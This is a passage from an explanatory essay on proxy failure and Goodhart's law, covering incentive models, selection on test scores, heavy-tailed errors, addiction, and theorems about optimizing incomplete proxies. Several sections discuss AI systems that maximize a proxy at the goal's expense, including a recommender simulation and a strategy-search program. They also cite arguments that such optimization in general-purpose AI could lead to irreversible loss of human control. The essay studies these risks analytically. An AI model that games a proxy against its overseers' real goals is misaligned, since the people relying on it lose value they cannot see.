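| Reward per unit | Effort on the two tasks | Goal | Cost of effort | Surplus |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0, 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| 1 | 1, 0 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 2, 0 | 2 | 2 | 0 |
| 3 | 3, 0 | 3 | 4.5 | −1.5 |
| Ideal, if both tasks were measurable | 1, 1 | 2 | 1 | 1 |

With a reward of 1, the employer and worker together get half the ideal surplus, even though the worker ignores the second task. A reward of 2 wipes out the gain, and a reward of 3 leaves them worse off than no reward and no work. A moderate reward on an imperfect proxy can therefore be much better than none.

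The goal never declines in this example and is highest at the largest reward, where it exceeds the ideal level. The surplus turns negative because a single task exhausts the worker, and the effort required for the last units of that task outweighs their value.

The example also has no action that raises only the proxy, since the first task raises both the proxy and the goal, and the second raises only the goal. Suppose we add an equally tiring third activity that raises only the proxy, like tapping one key. The worker now puts *b* into the first task and *b* into the third. The goal is still *b*, but the effort costs *b*², so the surplus is *b* − *b*². The best reward falls from 1 to 0.5, and the best surplus from 0.5 to 0.25. A reward of 1, which was ideal before, now yields zero surplus.

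John and colleagues report that economic models of this kind repeatedly reach the same result, namely that the more a measure can be distorted, the weaker the best reward becomes. The angle γ that Braganza uses to describe the quality of a proxy shows how much weaker. If one treats the weights of the tasks in the goal and in the proxy as two arrows, γ is the angle between them. With the cost of effort used here, the best attainable share of the ideal surplus is

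cos²γ.

The angle is 45° in the original example, which gives a share of a half, and 60° after adding the third activity, which gives a quarter. At 80° the share is only 3%, but still above zero. So at any angle below 90°, some small reward is better than none.

### When tasks compete for time

That conclusion depends on two features of Baker's example: the worker does nothing without a reward, and effort on one task does not make the other harder. A reward can do serious harm in jobs where tasks compete for the worker's attention, which Bengt Holmström and Paul Milgrom analysed in 1991.

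Suppose a translator works a fixed ten hours, spending *a*₁ translating and *a*₂ checking. The employer's goal is √(*a*₁*a*₂), so the work is worthless if the translator skips either task. A translator on a fixed salary who doesn't mind how the hours are divided will split them equally if asked. If the employer then pays a bonus, however small, for each hour of translating, the translator has a reason to stop checking altogether.

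| Hours translating | Hours checking | Goal |
|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 | 5.0 |
| 6 | 4 | 4.9 |
| 8 | 2 | 4.0 |
| 9 | 1 | 3.0 |
| 10 | 0 | 0 |

The first hour the translator moves reduces the goal by only 2%, while the last reduces it from 3 to 0. An employer who tried the bonus and saw a small shift might reasonably conclude that the bonus was harmless.

The sudden jump from an equal split to 10 and 0 happens because the translator is indifferent. Most people care at least somewhat about doing their job properly. If the translator values each unit of the goal at *g*, and the bonus is *b* per hour of translating, the translator maximizes

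*g*√(*a*₁*a*₂) + *b a*₁,

and the goal comes out at

5/√(1 + (*b*/*g*)²).

A bonus half as large as *g* lowers the goal from 5 to about 4.5, a bonus equal to *g* lowers it to about 3.5, and a bonus ten times as large as *g* lowers it to about 0.5. With professional pride, the goal therefore declines gradually instead of collapsing suddenly, but any bonus still lowers it because the translator was already dividing the hours in the best way.

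Rewarding an incomplete measure therefore helps an employer whose workers would otherwise do little, but harms one whose workers already do a balanced job. Later theorems about limited resources generalize the second case. Only field data can show how common each case is.

Economists developed these models partly to explain why so many firms pay fixed wages even though they could pay for measured performance. John and colleagues attribute this to the risk of proxy failure. Economists also often treat how common fixed wages are as evidence that they work best. This assumes that market competition eliminates firms with bad pay schemes. Braganza doubts that anything comparable eliminates bad measures in a whole academic or economic system.

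### Selection among laboratories

The teacher and the translator deliberately respond to a reward, but Smaldino and McElreath showed that a similar shift can occur without such a response. In their model, research methods pass from one generation of scientists to the next, and academic competition selects among the methods by publication output, although the goal is rigorous research that others can replicate. According to Braganza, they found that less rigorous methods came to dominate under most plausible circumstances. Their model "does not assume that anyone actively alters their methods in response to incentives".

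Selection can spread hasty methods even if every scientist sincerely uses the methods they were taught. Suppose careful laboratories publish two papers a year and hasty ones publish three, and each kind trains new laboratory heads in proportion to its papers. If one laboratory in ten is hasty initially, the ratio of hasty to careful laboratories grows by half in each generation. After five generations, 46% of laboratories are hasty, and after ten, 86%. If hasty laboratories published no more than careful ones, their share would not grow. Selection, like rewards, therefore pushes agents towards the proxy only when there is an easier way to raise the proxy than doing careful work.

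Smaldino and McElreath acknowledged that their model might omit countervailing forces. Its simulated scientists cannot perceive the goal, so concern for good research cannot influence what they do. Braganza's simulated agents do have such a concern, and competition can also make them work harder.

He typically simulated 100 agents. Each has some talent, chooses an effort *e*, and follows a practice with an angle θ measured from the proxy axis. Its output is

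proxy = *e* cos θ, goal = *e* cos(γ − θ).

In Braganza's model, the cost of effort is *e*² divided by talent. At the usual angle between goal and proxy (γ = 45°), an agent with a purely goal-oriented practice must work 41% harder than one with a purely proxy-oriented practice to reach the same proxy score. Its effort cost is then twice as high, because cost grows with the square of effort. The argument's third premise, that proxy-only routes have a low cost, is therefore built into the model's geometry.

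Each round begins with a decision phase, in which agents take turns looking at the current scores and adjusting their effort to maximize their utility. Utility combines a moral reward of *g* per unit of the goal, a gain or loss from competition, and the cost of effort. The intensity of competition, *c*, is the share of agents who lose, so at *c* = 0.9 only the top tenth win. Falling short of the winning score lowers utility 2.25 times as much as exceeding it by the same amount raises it, a figure Braganza took from psychological research on how people weigh losses and gains. In the evolution phase that follows, newcomers replace eliminated losers and copy a winner's practice with a small random change, but they do not inherit talent.

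Braganza first ran the simulation for 100 rounds without any moral reward. Some competition was useful because it made agents work harder and kept talented ones in the system. It also moved the average practice towards the proxy, and did so faster as it intensified. With γ at 45°, both the average proxy score and the average contribution to the goal were highest at a *c* of about 0.6. Beyond that, so many agents had no hope of winning that average effort fell. Agents with goal-oriented practices were especially likely to give up, and some talented losers contributed more to the goal than many winners.

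When he set γ to 90°, the proxy still peaked at about 0.6, but the goal peaked at much weaker competition. Someone who could see only the proxy would have chosen too much competition and had no sign that anything was wrong.

He then ran it for 10,000 rounds with γ at 45° and a moderate moral reward. As in his preprint, practices stopped short of full corruption. They settled at about the same angle for every intensity of competition, and stronger or weaker competition changed only how quickly they reached it. Agents whose practices drifted further contributed less to the goal, so they got less moral reward for each unit of effort. On average they did not work hard enough to survive, even though they could produce the proxy with less effort than their rivals.

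In another version, agents could choose their practice as well as their effort. The population settled much faster, at about twice the angle from the proxy axis. Deliberate choice reduced the corruption because agents who cared about the goal could act on it instead of being stuck with the practice they had inherited. This result counts against the idea that proxies fail mainly because people scheme.

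These results held up when Braganza varied the parameters one at a time and when he replaced the selection rule with one that favoured agents in proportion to their scores. But the agents were simulated, and every version assumed that proxy-oriented practices produce the proxy more easily. Both models show that where easy proxy-only practices exist, selection can spread them without anyone intending it, but they don't show how common such practices are in real laboratories.

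### Dopamine and addiction

The argument also applies to addiction, where neural representations of possible actions compete within a single brain for attention, energy and time. The proxy is dopamine, which researchers associate more closely with wanting something than with liking it, although people often call it a pleasure chemical.

When an action turns out better than expected, a burst of dopamine strengthens the connections between neurons that represent it, and the brain gives that action a higher priority. For a hungry person, eating is a shared action because it both triggers dopamine and nourishes the body. A drug that interferes with the dopamine system can trigger the signal without any such benefit, so taking it is a proxy-only action. The brain strengthens drug-seeking much as it would strengthen the habit of going to a good restaurant. Repeated use also makes the brain less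 sensitive to dopamine, so the person needs larger doses and everything else seems less worth doing.

Sacco (2024), in *It's the biology, stupid! Proxy failures in economic decision making*, accepts this account of drugs and stresses that dopamine signals a prediction error, the difference between the reward a person receives and the one they expected. This may help explain why the problem persists. If a meal is as good as expected, there is no error and little more to learn. But a drug that produces the signal chemically could keep creating an apparent error however often the person takes it.

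Neural representations have no intentions, so this is strong evidence that proxy failure does not require agents to have them. Human intentions are often involved earlier in the causal chain, however. Sacco points to the massive production and marketing of "super-addictive goods" that exploit the dopamine system, and the firms that make them know what sells. A vulnerable signal also does not make addiction inevitable. John and colleagues note that most people consciously restrain such impulses every day, and that childhood experience, law and social norms also affect the risk.

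Specifying the goal is harder. The economists Gary Becker and Kevin Murphy argued in 1988 that addicts' behaviour reflects their preferences. If the goal is whatever people choose, a person who chooses the drug has achieved it, and there is no proxy failure. John and colleagues reject this definition because it rules out neural proxy failure by assumption. They need a goal that can differ from what people choose, and they allow it to be fitness, utility or wellbeing.

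In a commentary published with their article, George Ainslie replied that the brain rewards addictive choices in the same way as any other choice. He argued that they differ only in their time course, because an addict's preference for the drug is temporary. Someone who wants a drink at nine in the evening and regrets it by breakfast has a goal that outlasts the craving, so we can say the drink defeated that goal. On this view, a person who calmly and consistently preferred to drink would not be a case of proxy failure, except perhaps by the standard of evolutionary fitness.

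Sacco objects to treating utility as the goal. He argues that economists confuse pleasure with survival and health, which an organism is regulated to achieve. The brain pursues these goals by anticipating the body's needs and balancing several demands at once, which biologists call allostasis. People also seek meaning, autonomy and connection with others, which a single measure of pleasure cannot capture. He concludes that economic policies based on utility will systematically produce proxy failures.

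This objection affects the choice of goal more than the mechanism. Sacco describes dopamine as a "scalar approximation of expected net benefits", which is close to what John and colleagues mean by a proxy, and he agrees that drugs disrupt it. But if health, autonomy and connection are separate goals with no fixed way to weigh them against each other, the same habit can serve one and damage another. A nightly drink with friends may strengthen a friendship and harm the liver, and whether the dopamine signal has failed then depends on how much friendship and health each matter.

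## When selecting on a proxy weakens its link to the goal

The teachers and laboratories in the previous section changed, either because someone rewarded them or because one kind displaced another. But a proxy can lose much of its correlation with the goal without any such change, just because we look only at the candidates with the highest scores.

### Admitting the top tenth

Suppose a college wants students who will do well on its course, so it ranks 1,000 applicants by an entrance test and admits the top 100. Nobody crams or cheats. Test scores and later performance are each normally distributed among applicants, with a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The two are linearly related, with a correlation of 0.7.

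The admitted applicants average about 1.755 on the test. Their average on the goal is the correlation times that figure:

0.7 × 1.755 ≈ 1.23.

The college therefore gets students who are well above average, though not by as much as their scores suggest. If it could have selected on the goal itself, the average would have been 1.755, so selecting on the test achieves 70% of the possible gain.

Among the admitted students, however, the correlation between test and performance is only about 0.37. Their test scores have a standard deviation *s* of 0.411 instead of 1, and the correlation within the group is

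ρ*s* / √(1 − ρ² + ρ²*s*²),

where ρ is the original 0.7. The test is as accurate as it ever was, and an extra point on it still predicts an extra 0.7 points of performance. But the admitted students' scores are close together, while everything else that affects performance varies as much as before and so explains more of the differences between them.

| Selected on the proxy | Correlation within the group | Average goal |
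|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.70 | 0 |
| Top half | 0.51 | 0.56 |
| Top 10% | 0.37 | 1.23 |
| Top 1% | 0.29 | 1.87 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.25 | 2.36 |
| One in a million | 0.18 | 3.46 |

The correlation weakens in every row while the goal improves. So if a college finds that test scores barely predict grades among its own students, it can't conclude from this that applicants have learned to game the test, or that it would do as well without the test.

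### When the errors have heavy tails

This result depends on the bell curves. El-Mhamdi and Hoang (2024), in *On Goodhart's law, with an application to value alignment*, studied what happens with other distributions. They write the proxy as the goal plus a discrepancy,

*M* = *G* + ξ,

and in most of their theorems the discrepancy ξ is independent of the goal. They then select an ever smaller top fraction on *M*. The outcome depends on the tail of the discrepancy, meaning how quickly its extreme values become rare. In a normal distribution they become rare extremely fast. In a power-law distribution they become rare much more slowly, so freak errors keep turning up.

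An invented example shows the difference. Suppose candidates' true quality is spread evenly between 0 and 1, and each candidate's score is that quality plus an independent error. In one version, the error follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 0.1. In the other, it follows a power law, with a minimum of 0.1 and a probability of (0.1/*x*)³ of exceeding any larger number *x*. The overall correlation between score and quality is about 0.95 in both versions.

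| Selected on the proxy | Average goal, exponential errors | Average goal, power-law errors |
|---|---|---|
| Everyone | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| Top half | 0.74 | 0.75 |
| Top 10% | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Top 1% | 0.90 | 0.85 |
| Top 0.1% | 0.90 | 0.72 |
| One in 10,000 | 0.90 | 0.61 |
| One in a million | 0.90 | 0.52 |

The two versions give almost the same results until selection becomes stricter than the top 10%. To see why they then diverge, compare the best possible candidate, with a quality of 1, to the worst, with a quality of 0. If the cut-off is 2, the best candidate needs an error of at least 1 and the worst needs at least 2. With power-law errors, this makes the best candidate eight times as likely to get in. If the cut-off is 10, they need errors of at least 9 and 10, and the best candidate is only 1.4 times as likely to get in. With power-law errors, a very strict cut-off therefore selects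 for large errors and hardly distinguishes between good and bad candidates. With exponential errors, the best candidate's advantage stays the same however high the cut-off, so the average goal levels off. With normal errors, the advantage keeps growing, and the average would slowly approach 1.

If errors follow a power law, the correlation between score and quality can even become negative among the selected candidates, so that higher scorers tend to be worse. With a cut-off of 2, the best selected candidates average 2.5 and the worst average 3, because candidates who needed a larger error to get in tend to exceed the cut-off by more.

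El-Mhamdi and Hoang derive rough limits on how selective a regulator can safely be. If the overall correlation ρ is 0.99 and all the variables are normally distributed, a regulator using their formula can select about one candidate in 50 billion before the correlation becomes a concern. For heavy-tailed discrepancies, they suggest selecting at least the top fraction √(1/ρ² − 1) of candidates, which is 14% at the same correlation. This rule can be too cautious. In the power-law example above, it would mean stopping at the top 30%, but the average goal value keeps rising until about the top 8%.

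Their rule also assumes that the goal has an upper limit. Suppose instead that the goal, like the discrepancy, follows a power law. If the goal has the heavier tail, the correlation between proxy and goal among the top candidates tends to 1, so the proxy gets better as selection gets stricter. If the discrepancy has the heavier tail, the correlation eventually turns negative, but this can require very strict selection. In one of their calculations, it happened only when they selected about one candidate in four million.

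Selection can do worse than choosing at random only if the errors depend on quality. If they are independent of it, better candidates are at least as likely to get in as worse ones, because they never need a larger error to reach the cut-off. The selected group therefore can't be worse on average than the whole population. The fall from 0.92 to 0.52 in the table is a loss compared with milder selection, but not compared with choosing at random.

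### Four outcomes, with or without independence

*The Strong, Weak and Benign Goodhart's law* (Majka and El-Mhamdi, 2025) drops the assumption of independence and formally defines four outcomes. Let *r*(*m*) be the correlation between proxy and goal among candidates who score above *m*, and let *a*(*m*) be their average goal value. The definitions describe how *r*(*m*) and *a*(*m*) change as *m* rises towards the highest possible score.

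| Outcome | Correlation *r*(*m*) | Average goal *a*(*m*) |
|---|---|---|
| No Goodhart | Positive for every *m* beyond some point | Tends to the highest possible value |
| Benign | Tends to 0 | Tends to the highest possible value |
| Weak | No condition | Beyond some point, stays below a fixed level that is less than the highest possible value |
| Strong | No condition | Tends to the lowest possible value |

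The categories overlap. Every strong case also meets the definition of a weak one. The college admissions example is benign and also fits the formal definition of "no Goodhart", because its correlation stays positive as it falls to zero.

The meaning of "strong" has also changed. El-Mhamdi and Hoang used it for cases where further selection harms the goal, including the power-law example above. Under the 2025 definitions, that example is only weak, because the average goal value falls back to 0.5 rather than 0. "Weak" can therefore describe either a harmless plateau or the loss of nearly everything selection had gained.

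In Majka and El-Mhamdi's benign case, the goal and the discrepancy are jointly normal and may be correlated. As long as the goal varies more than the discrepancy, stricter selection on the proxy raises the average goal without limit, while the correlation between proxy and goal falls to zero. Dependence between the goal and the discrepancy makes little difference here because this condition guarantees that the proxy and the goal are positively correlated before selection, and under normal distributions the average goal keeps rising with the proxy even at the extremes.

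Their strong case is very different. The goal follows an exponential distribution with a mean of 1, and the worse a candidate is, the more likely it is to have a huge discrepancy. In one version of their formula, a candidate with goal value *g* has a discrepancy above *x* with probability

exp(−*g*(*x*⁴ − 1)), for *x* above 1.

A candidate with a goal value of 1 has about a three in ten million chance of a discrepancy above 2, compared with 86% for a candidate with a goal value of 0.01. It is as if the companies with the least real business could report the most extreme profits.

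The proxy nevertheless looks very good at first. Its overall correlation with the goal is 0.88, and the average goal value rises from 1 across all candidates to about 4.6 in the top 2% by proxy score and 5.6 in the top one in 4,400. The average then falls to about 0.6 in the top one in 49,000 and 0.02 in the top one in 160,000, because at that level candidates with high goal values are rarer than nearly worthless ones with very large discrepancies.

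Majka and El-Mhamdi stress that the goal falls faster in this model when the discrepancy has a lighter tail, the opposite of what one might expect. This is true if we measure selection by the cut-off score, but if we measure it by the fraction selected, their formulas imply that the tail makes no difference in the limit, where the average goal equals that fraction. The more important finding is that a heavy tail combined with the wrong kind of dependence can push the goal to its minimum.

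El-Mhamdi and Hoang had already shown that the average value of the goal can fall without limit when the discrepancy between proxy and goal depends on the goal. In their construction, the discrepancy has an average of zero and the same variance at every level of the goal, but its tail is heavier where the goal is worse. Checking the average and variance of the proxy's errors at each level would therefore not reveal the problem.

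### Unethical strategies and the shape of returns

John and colleagues cite a different result, from *An unethical optimization principle* (Beale, Battey and colleagues, 2020), when they link heavy tails to proxy failure. The paper considers a program that searches for the most profitable business strategy, such as a way of pricing insurance. It defines a strategy as unethical if customers, regulators or others might later impose a penalty for it. One example is a 2018 newspaper report that several insurers quoted a fictitious driver called Mohammed Smith appreciably more than an otherwise identical John Smith. The program ranks strategies only by their apparent return, which leaves out the penalty. Unethical strategies therefore tend to look more profitable than they are, and their apparent returns are also likely to vary more.

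Beale and colleagues asked how likely the program is to choose an unethical strategy after searching a very large number. If apparent returns follow a normal distribution, the probability tends to 1 however rare unethical strategies are, provided they have any advantage in average or spread. If returns follow a power law with index ν, and those of unethical strategies are more spread out by a factor of 1 + *c*, the search multiplies the odds of an unethical choice by only

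(1 + *c*)^ν.

Heavier tails, which correspond to smaller values of ν, reduce the risk. Suppose 5% of strategies are unethical and their returns are 50% more spread out than the others' (*c* = 0.5). With ν = 7, the odds of choosing an unethical strategy rise 17-fold, and the program chooses one 47% of the time. With ν = 2, it does so only 11% of the time.

John and colleagues cite the work for the opposite claim, writing that heavier tails in outcomes have been "linked to an increased probability of proxy failure". But in the 2019 preprint of the same work, *An Unethical Optimization Principle*, Beale, Battey and colleagues wrote that the probability of an unethical choice decreases as returns become heavier-tailed, though it stays appreciably above the share of unethical strategies.

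The result doesn't contradict El-Mhamdi and Hoang's theorems, which concern the tail of the discrepancy between proxy and goal, while Beale and colleagues describe the tail of the proxy itself. When apparent returns have thin tails, the best strategies are nearly tied, so a small unethical advantage decides which one is chosen. When the tails are heavy, the best strategy is usually far ahead, so a small advantage matters less. Beale and colleagues calculate how often the program chooses an unethical strategy, not how much harm that choice does, so rare unethical choices could still be worse overall if the penalties for them were enormous.

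### Do complex systems have heavier tails?

John and colleagues hypothesize that complex systems are more prone to proxy failure, partly because such systems may produce more unstable and nonlinear relationships. These may lead to heavier tails, which may make proxy failure more likely.

The first step is doubtful if "complex" only means that many causal paths lead to the proxy, because many paths alone do not produce heavy tails. If a test score contains hundreds of small, independent errors that add up, the central limit theorem implies that their total will be roughly normally distributed. Heavy tails are more likely when errors multiply or reinforce one another, as when a song becomes more popular because it is already popular.

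El-Mhamdi and Hoang also suspect feedback, and they simulated a small example of it. A program recommends content to a user whose taste gradually shifts towards what it has already shown. The proxy is the user's predicted satisfaction, calculated as if this shift were much weaker than it is. They tried 100,000 settings of the program, across which proxy and goal had a correlation of 0.8. The setting with the highest proxy score, 61,099, scored only 986 on the goal, while another setting scored 56,539 on the goal. The discrepancies between proxy and goal appeared to have a heavy tail.

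They don't regard this toy model as compelling evidence about real systems, but it is still useful for assessing the complexity hypothesis. The model has one user, one program and one feedback loop, so hardly anyone would call it complex, yet its proxy failed badly. This suggests that feedback may matter more than the number of causal paths, although a single simulation can't establish that.

The argument's next step, that heavier tails lead to more failure, holds only for some tails. A heavy-tailed discrepancy between proxy and goal is dangerous if the goal's tail is lighter, but a heavy-tailed goal makes the proxy more reliable at high values. If complexity makes both tails heavier, it could make failure either more or less likely overall. John and colleagues refer only to tails in "outcome distributions", so it's unclear which tail they mean. A proper test would compare the two tails in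 simple and complex systems, which requires measuring the goal independently of the proxy.

Their other reasons for the hypothesis, such as the larger number of easy ways to raise the proxy, don't depend on tails, so they would hold even if every distribution were normal.

### If nobody knows the tail

A regulator usually can't check which theorem applies. Maier, Maier and David argue in *Take Goodhart Seriously* (October 2025) that this ignorance is unavoidable for general-purpose AI. Developers train such systems to satisfy human preferences, which nobody can write down as a complete mathematical formula. Without that formula, nobody can calculate the discrepancy between the proxy and the goal, so its tail is unknown too. Training adds further errors because developers have limited data and computing power.

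Maier and colleagues argue that the strong outcome, in the 2024 sense where further optimization harms the goal, is "a plausible default". Avoiding it requires the discrepancy to have a thinner tail than the goal, which they think is unlikely because the discrepancy can grow along any of the many dimensions that the proxy leaves unconstrained. They want a principled limit on optimization because nobody can tell in advance where further optimization starts to do harm, and particularly because they expect the resulting failures to include an irreversible loss of human control.

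An unknown tail is as compatible with a benign outcome as with the strong one, so the case for the strong outcome rests mainly on the argument from unconstrained dimensions, which is suggestive at best. It gives a reason to think that the discrepancy can become large, but the theorems depend on how quickly large discrepancies become rare compared with large values of the goal. Many separate sources of error could also partly cancel out. And even a heavy tail can't make selection worse than choosing at random unless the errors depend on the goal in a harmful way. Maier and colleagues add that optimization will sacrifice features the proxy omits in exchange for small gains in the proxy. This would create the harmful dependence, but it rests on a separate argument about trade-offs between features.

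They acknowledge that the existing theorems cover only particular families of distributions. The theorems also describe selection from a fixed set of candidates as the cut-off rises without limit. Real training stops at a finite point, so a developer can't learn from a result about the limit whether the harm begins at the top 8% or the top one in four million.

The case for caution is stronger because it doesn't require the strong outcome to be the default. Suppose further optimization has a 90% chance of gaining one unit of whatever the developer values and a 10% chance of losing *L* units. Stopping is better on average whenever *L* is greater than 9. If the possible loss is an irreversible catastrophe, a developer might reasonably stop even if they think the benign outcome is much more likely. Continuing makes more sense when the worst result is a bad list of film recommendations.

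Maier and colleagues suggest limiting the model's capacity or ending training early to leave a safety margin. But without knowing where harm begins, nobody can say how large the margin should be or whether training has already passed that point.

Regulators can sometimes reduce their ignorance, because people can often judge whether a particular result is good even if they can't define "good" in general. Beale and colleagues recommend ranking a large sample of strategies by apparent return and carefully inspecting the top few by hand, where problems are likely to be concentrated. This audit can detect a proxy that is already failing, but it may not give advance warning. In the strong example above, an auditor who examined the top one in 4,400 candidates would have found an average goal of 5.6, better than in the top 2%, and would have had no reason to expect the collapse at one in 49,000.

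## When maximizing a proxy makes the goal worse

An agent can do serious harm by sacrificing what the proxy omits for small gains in the proxy, like the translator who stopped checking to earn a bonus. Two papers cover a general version of this trade-off, with any number of features, but their conclusions differ on when it leaves the regulator worse off.

### A world with limited resources

*Consequences of Misaligned AI* (Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell, 2021) describes the state of the world, *s*, as a list of features. The regulator values all of them, so the goal *U*(*s*) rises whenever any feature rises. Raising any feature also raises the state's cost, *C*(*s*), and only states with *C*(*s*) ≤ 0 are feasible. No feature *k* can fall below its floor, *b*ₖ.

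The regulator relies on an agent to change the world and gives it a proxy that depends on only some of the world's features. The agent moves gradually through feasible states until the proxy is as high as possible. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell assume nothing else about the agent's path.

Their example is a website that recommends content. Its designers care about advertising revenue, quality of engagement, diversity of content and community wellbeing, and the goal is the sum of these four values. Attention is finite, so the squares of the values can add up to at most 100. Diversity and wellbeing are harder to measure, so the proxy is revenue plus engagement. Suppose revenue and engagement start at 2 each, diversity and wellbeing start at 6 each, and no value can fall below 0.

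| Revenue and engagement (each) | Diversity and wellbeing (each) | Proxy | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 6 | 4 | 16 |
| 3.74 | 6 | 7.48 | 19.48 |
| 5 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
| 6.40 | 3 | 12.81 | 18.81 |
| 7 | 1 | 14 | 16 |
| 7.07 | 0 | 14.14 | 14.14 |

The goal rises at first because the site still has unused attention, and it peaks when all four features are equal. After that, the proxy keeps rising while the goal falls. The last step raises the proxy by 1% and lowers the goal by 12%, because revenue and engagement are already so high that a little more of either uses a lot of attention. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell plotted the same example and found that the goal eventually declined whichever two features they put in the proxy.

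### Why omitted features fall to their floor

Suppose the proxy rises with every feature it includes, and the agent eventually settles in a final state *f*. Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's first theorem is that every omitted feature *k* is then at its floor:

*f*ₖ = *b*ₖ.

Maximizing the proxy drives diversity to its floor. If diversity were still above the floor, the agent could cut it slightly, which would free some attention without changing the proxy. Shifting that attention to revenue would then raise the proxy, so the proxy was not yet at its maximum. The proof doesn't involve probabilities, so it holds whether or not any distribution has a heavy tail.

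Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell remark that this outcome "may not even be suboptimal". *Against Proxy Optimization*, a forthcoming paper by the philosopher Neth, gives a case where it is optimal. Two features, *x* and *y*, share a budget, *x* + *y* ≤ 5. The goal is *x* + 2*y* and the proxy is *y*. If neither feature can go below 0, maximizing the proxy leads to *x* = 0 and *y* = 5, and the goal reaches its maximum of 10.

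The proxy in this case is still imperfect, because it ranks the state (0, 1) above (4, 0) although the goal's value is 2 in the first and 4 in the second. Maximizing a proxy can therefore lead to the best possible outcome even when the proxy and the goal rank other states differently. Showing that full optimization does harm requires a further condition.

### The compactness condition

The condition Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell chose is that for every level *v*, the set of states with

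*U*(*s*) ≥ *v* and *C*(*s*) ≤ 0

is compact, which here means closed and bounded. The floors play no part in it. Roughly, if somebody changes the world far enough in any direction, either the resources run out or the goal falls below *v*. Diminishing returns can produce this. With some technical provisos, it is enough that the value a feature adds per unit of resource shrinks towards zero as the feature grows.

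Their second theorem shows that if compactness holds, fully optimizing any incomplete proxy will push the goal to or below any given value, however low, provided that an omitted feature has a low enough minimum. If compactness fails, this guarantee fails for at least one incomplete proxy.

Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell summarize this result as showing that optimizing any fixed incomplete proxy eventually leaves the regulator "arbitrarily worse off". The actual result is weaker because it assumes that each feature has a floor. With given floors, the goal can never fall below its value when every feature is at its floor, so the possible loss is finite. The loss becomes arbitrarily large only across a series of worlds with lower and lower floors.

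### Two starting points

Neth objects that compactness is too weak in one respect and too strong in another. His main example has two features, happiness *x* and beauty *y*, both with a floor of 0. A state is affordable if

2ˣ + 2ʸ ≤ 20,

so each extra unit of a feature costs twice as much as the one before. The goal is *x* + *y*. Beauty is hard to measure, so the proxy is *x* alone.

The ideal state is about (3.32, 3.32), where the goal is 6.64. The proxy is highest at about (4.25, 0), where the goal is only 4.25. Whether the regulator ends up worse off depends on the starting state. The table follows an agent that leaves beauty unchanged while it has spare resources.

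| Stage | Starting from (3, 3) | Goal | Starting from (2, 2) | Goal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 3) | 6 | (2, 2) | 4 |
| No spare resources left | (3.58, 3) | 6.58 | (4, 2) | 6 |
| Beauty down to 1 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 | (4.17, 1) | 5.17 |
| Beauty down to 0 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 | (4.25, 0) | 4.25 |

From (3, 3), full optimization lowers the goal from 6 to 4.25. From (2, 2), it raises the goal from 4 to 4.25. Compactness holds in both cases, so it does not guarantee that the goal ends up lower than it began. The gain from (2, 2) depends on the floor on beauty. If beauty could fall to −1, the goal would end at 3.29, and if it could fall to −10, the goal would end at −5.68.

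The regulator who starts at (2, 2) also goes too far. The goal reaches 6 along the way but then falls, so someone who compares only the start and the end would see a small improvement and miss the much larger one that was available.

Compactness is too strong because it excludes every goal that has a lowest possible value. Suppose we replace *x* + *y* by

1 / (1 + e^−(*x* + *y*)),

which squeezes the total into the range between 0 and 1 but ranks all states exactly as before. The agent behaves the same way and ends in the same corner, which is still worse than (3, 3). But compactness now fails. The goal is above 0 everywhere, so the set of affordable states with a goal of at least 0 extends downwards forever.

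Zhuang and Hadfield-Menell's condition suits their question, since a loss can't be arbitrarily large if the goal has a minimum. Most regulators would settle for knowing whether the proxy will leave them worse off than they are now, which Neth's conditions address.

### Minimal Balance and Actual Balance

Neth's weaker condition, Minimal Balance, is that the best affordable states all contain more than the minimum of some omitted feature. In symbols, if *U*(*s*) is as high as any affordable state allows, then

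*s*ₖ > *b*ₖ for some omitted feature *k*.

Full optimization drives every omitted feature to its minimum, so it must miss the ideal when Minimal Balance holds. The condition holds in the happiness and beauty example, because the ideal includes 3.32 units of beauty, but not in the example with the goal *x* + 2*y*, where the ideal contains no *x*.

Missing the ideal is compatible with a large improvement, so Neth adds a stronger condition about the initial state, *i*. Actual Balance requires an omitted feature *k* that is above its floor at the start, and whose complete loss would leave things worse than they are now whatever else improved:

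*i*ₖ > *b*ₖ, and *U*(*i*) > *U*(*s*) for every affordable *s* with *s*ₖ = *b*ₖ.

If this holds, full optimization leaves the goal lower than it was at the start. It holds at (3, 3), because the best attainable state without beauty has a goal of 4.25, which is less than the starting value of 6. It fails at (2, 2), where the goal starts at only 4.

Neth illustrates the condition with a university department that maximizes its number of publications. Publishing many more papers might make up for each being slightly less significant. But if the papers have no significance at all, no number of them could make up for that, and the department would have done better to carry on as before.

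Neither condition requires us to measure the goal precisely. Minimal Balance depends only on which states are best, and Actual Balance only on how states rank, so compressing the goal into the range from 0 to 1 affects neither. Actual Balance is sufficient but not necessary, because it covers every state in which *k* is at its floor, including many that the proxy would never lead to.

Neth's argument depends mostly on the word "minimized". A department whose papers have no significance at all is plausibly worse than a typical one today, but it is much harder to believe that any real department would go that far. The conclusion needs both Actual Balance and full optimization, and assuming a more extreme minimum makes Actual Balance more plausible but full optimization less so.

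Neth also defines two measures of how much the proxy costs the regulator. Ideal proxy loss compares the final state with the best affordable one, while actual proxy loss compares it with the start:

ideal loss = max *U* − *U*(*f*), actual loss = *U*(*i*) − *U*(*f*).

| Start | Ideal loss | Actual loss |
|---|---|---|
| (3, 3) | 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.40 | 6 − 4.25 = 1.75 |
| (2, 2) | 6.64 − 4.25 ≈ 2.40 | 4 − 4.25 = −0.25 |

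Starting at (3, 3) leads to both an ideal loss and an actual loss, while starting at (2, 2) leads to an ideal loss but an actual gain. Ideal loss matters to a regulator deciding whether to measure the goal properly. In this example, measuring beauty and maximizing the true total would be worth up to 2.40 units of value. Actual loss matters to a regulator whose only alternative is to do nothing.

### What the results assume

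These results rest on four assumptions about the regulator, the agent and the world.

- The proxy stays fixed. If the regulator replaces it when the goal starts to fall, the theorems no longer apply.
- The agent optimizes fully. An agent that starts at (3, 3) and stops once it has used up the spare resources leaves the goal at 6.58, higher than it began.
- The trade-offs are real. Giving up some of an omitted feature must free resources for an included one. The model therefore has no room for omitted features that help to produce the included ones, as sleep may help pupils to do well in tests.
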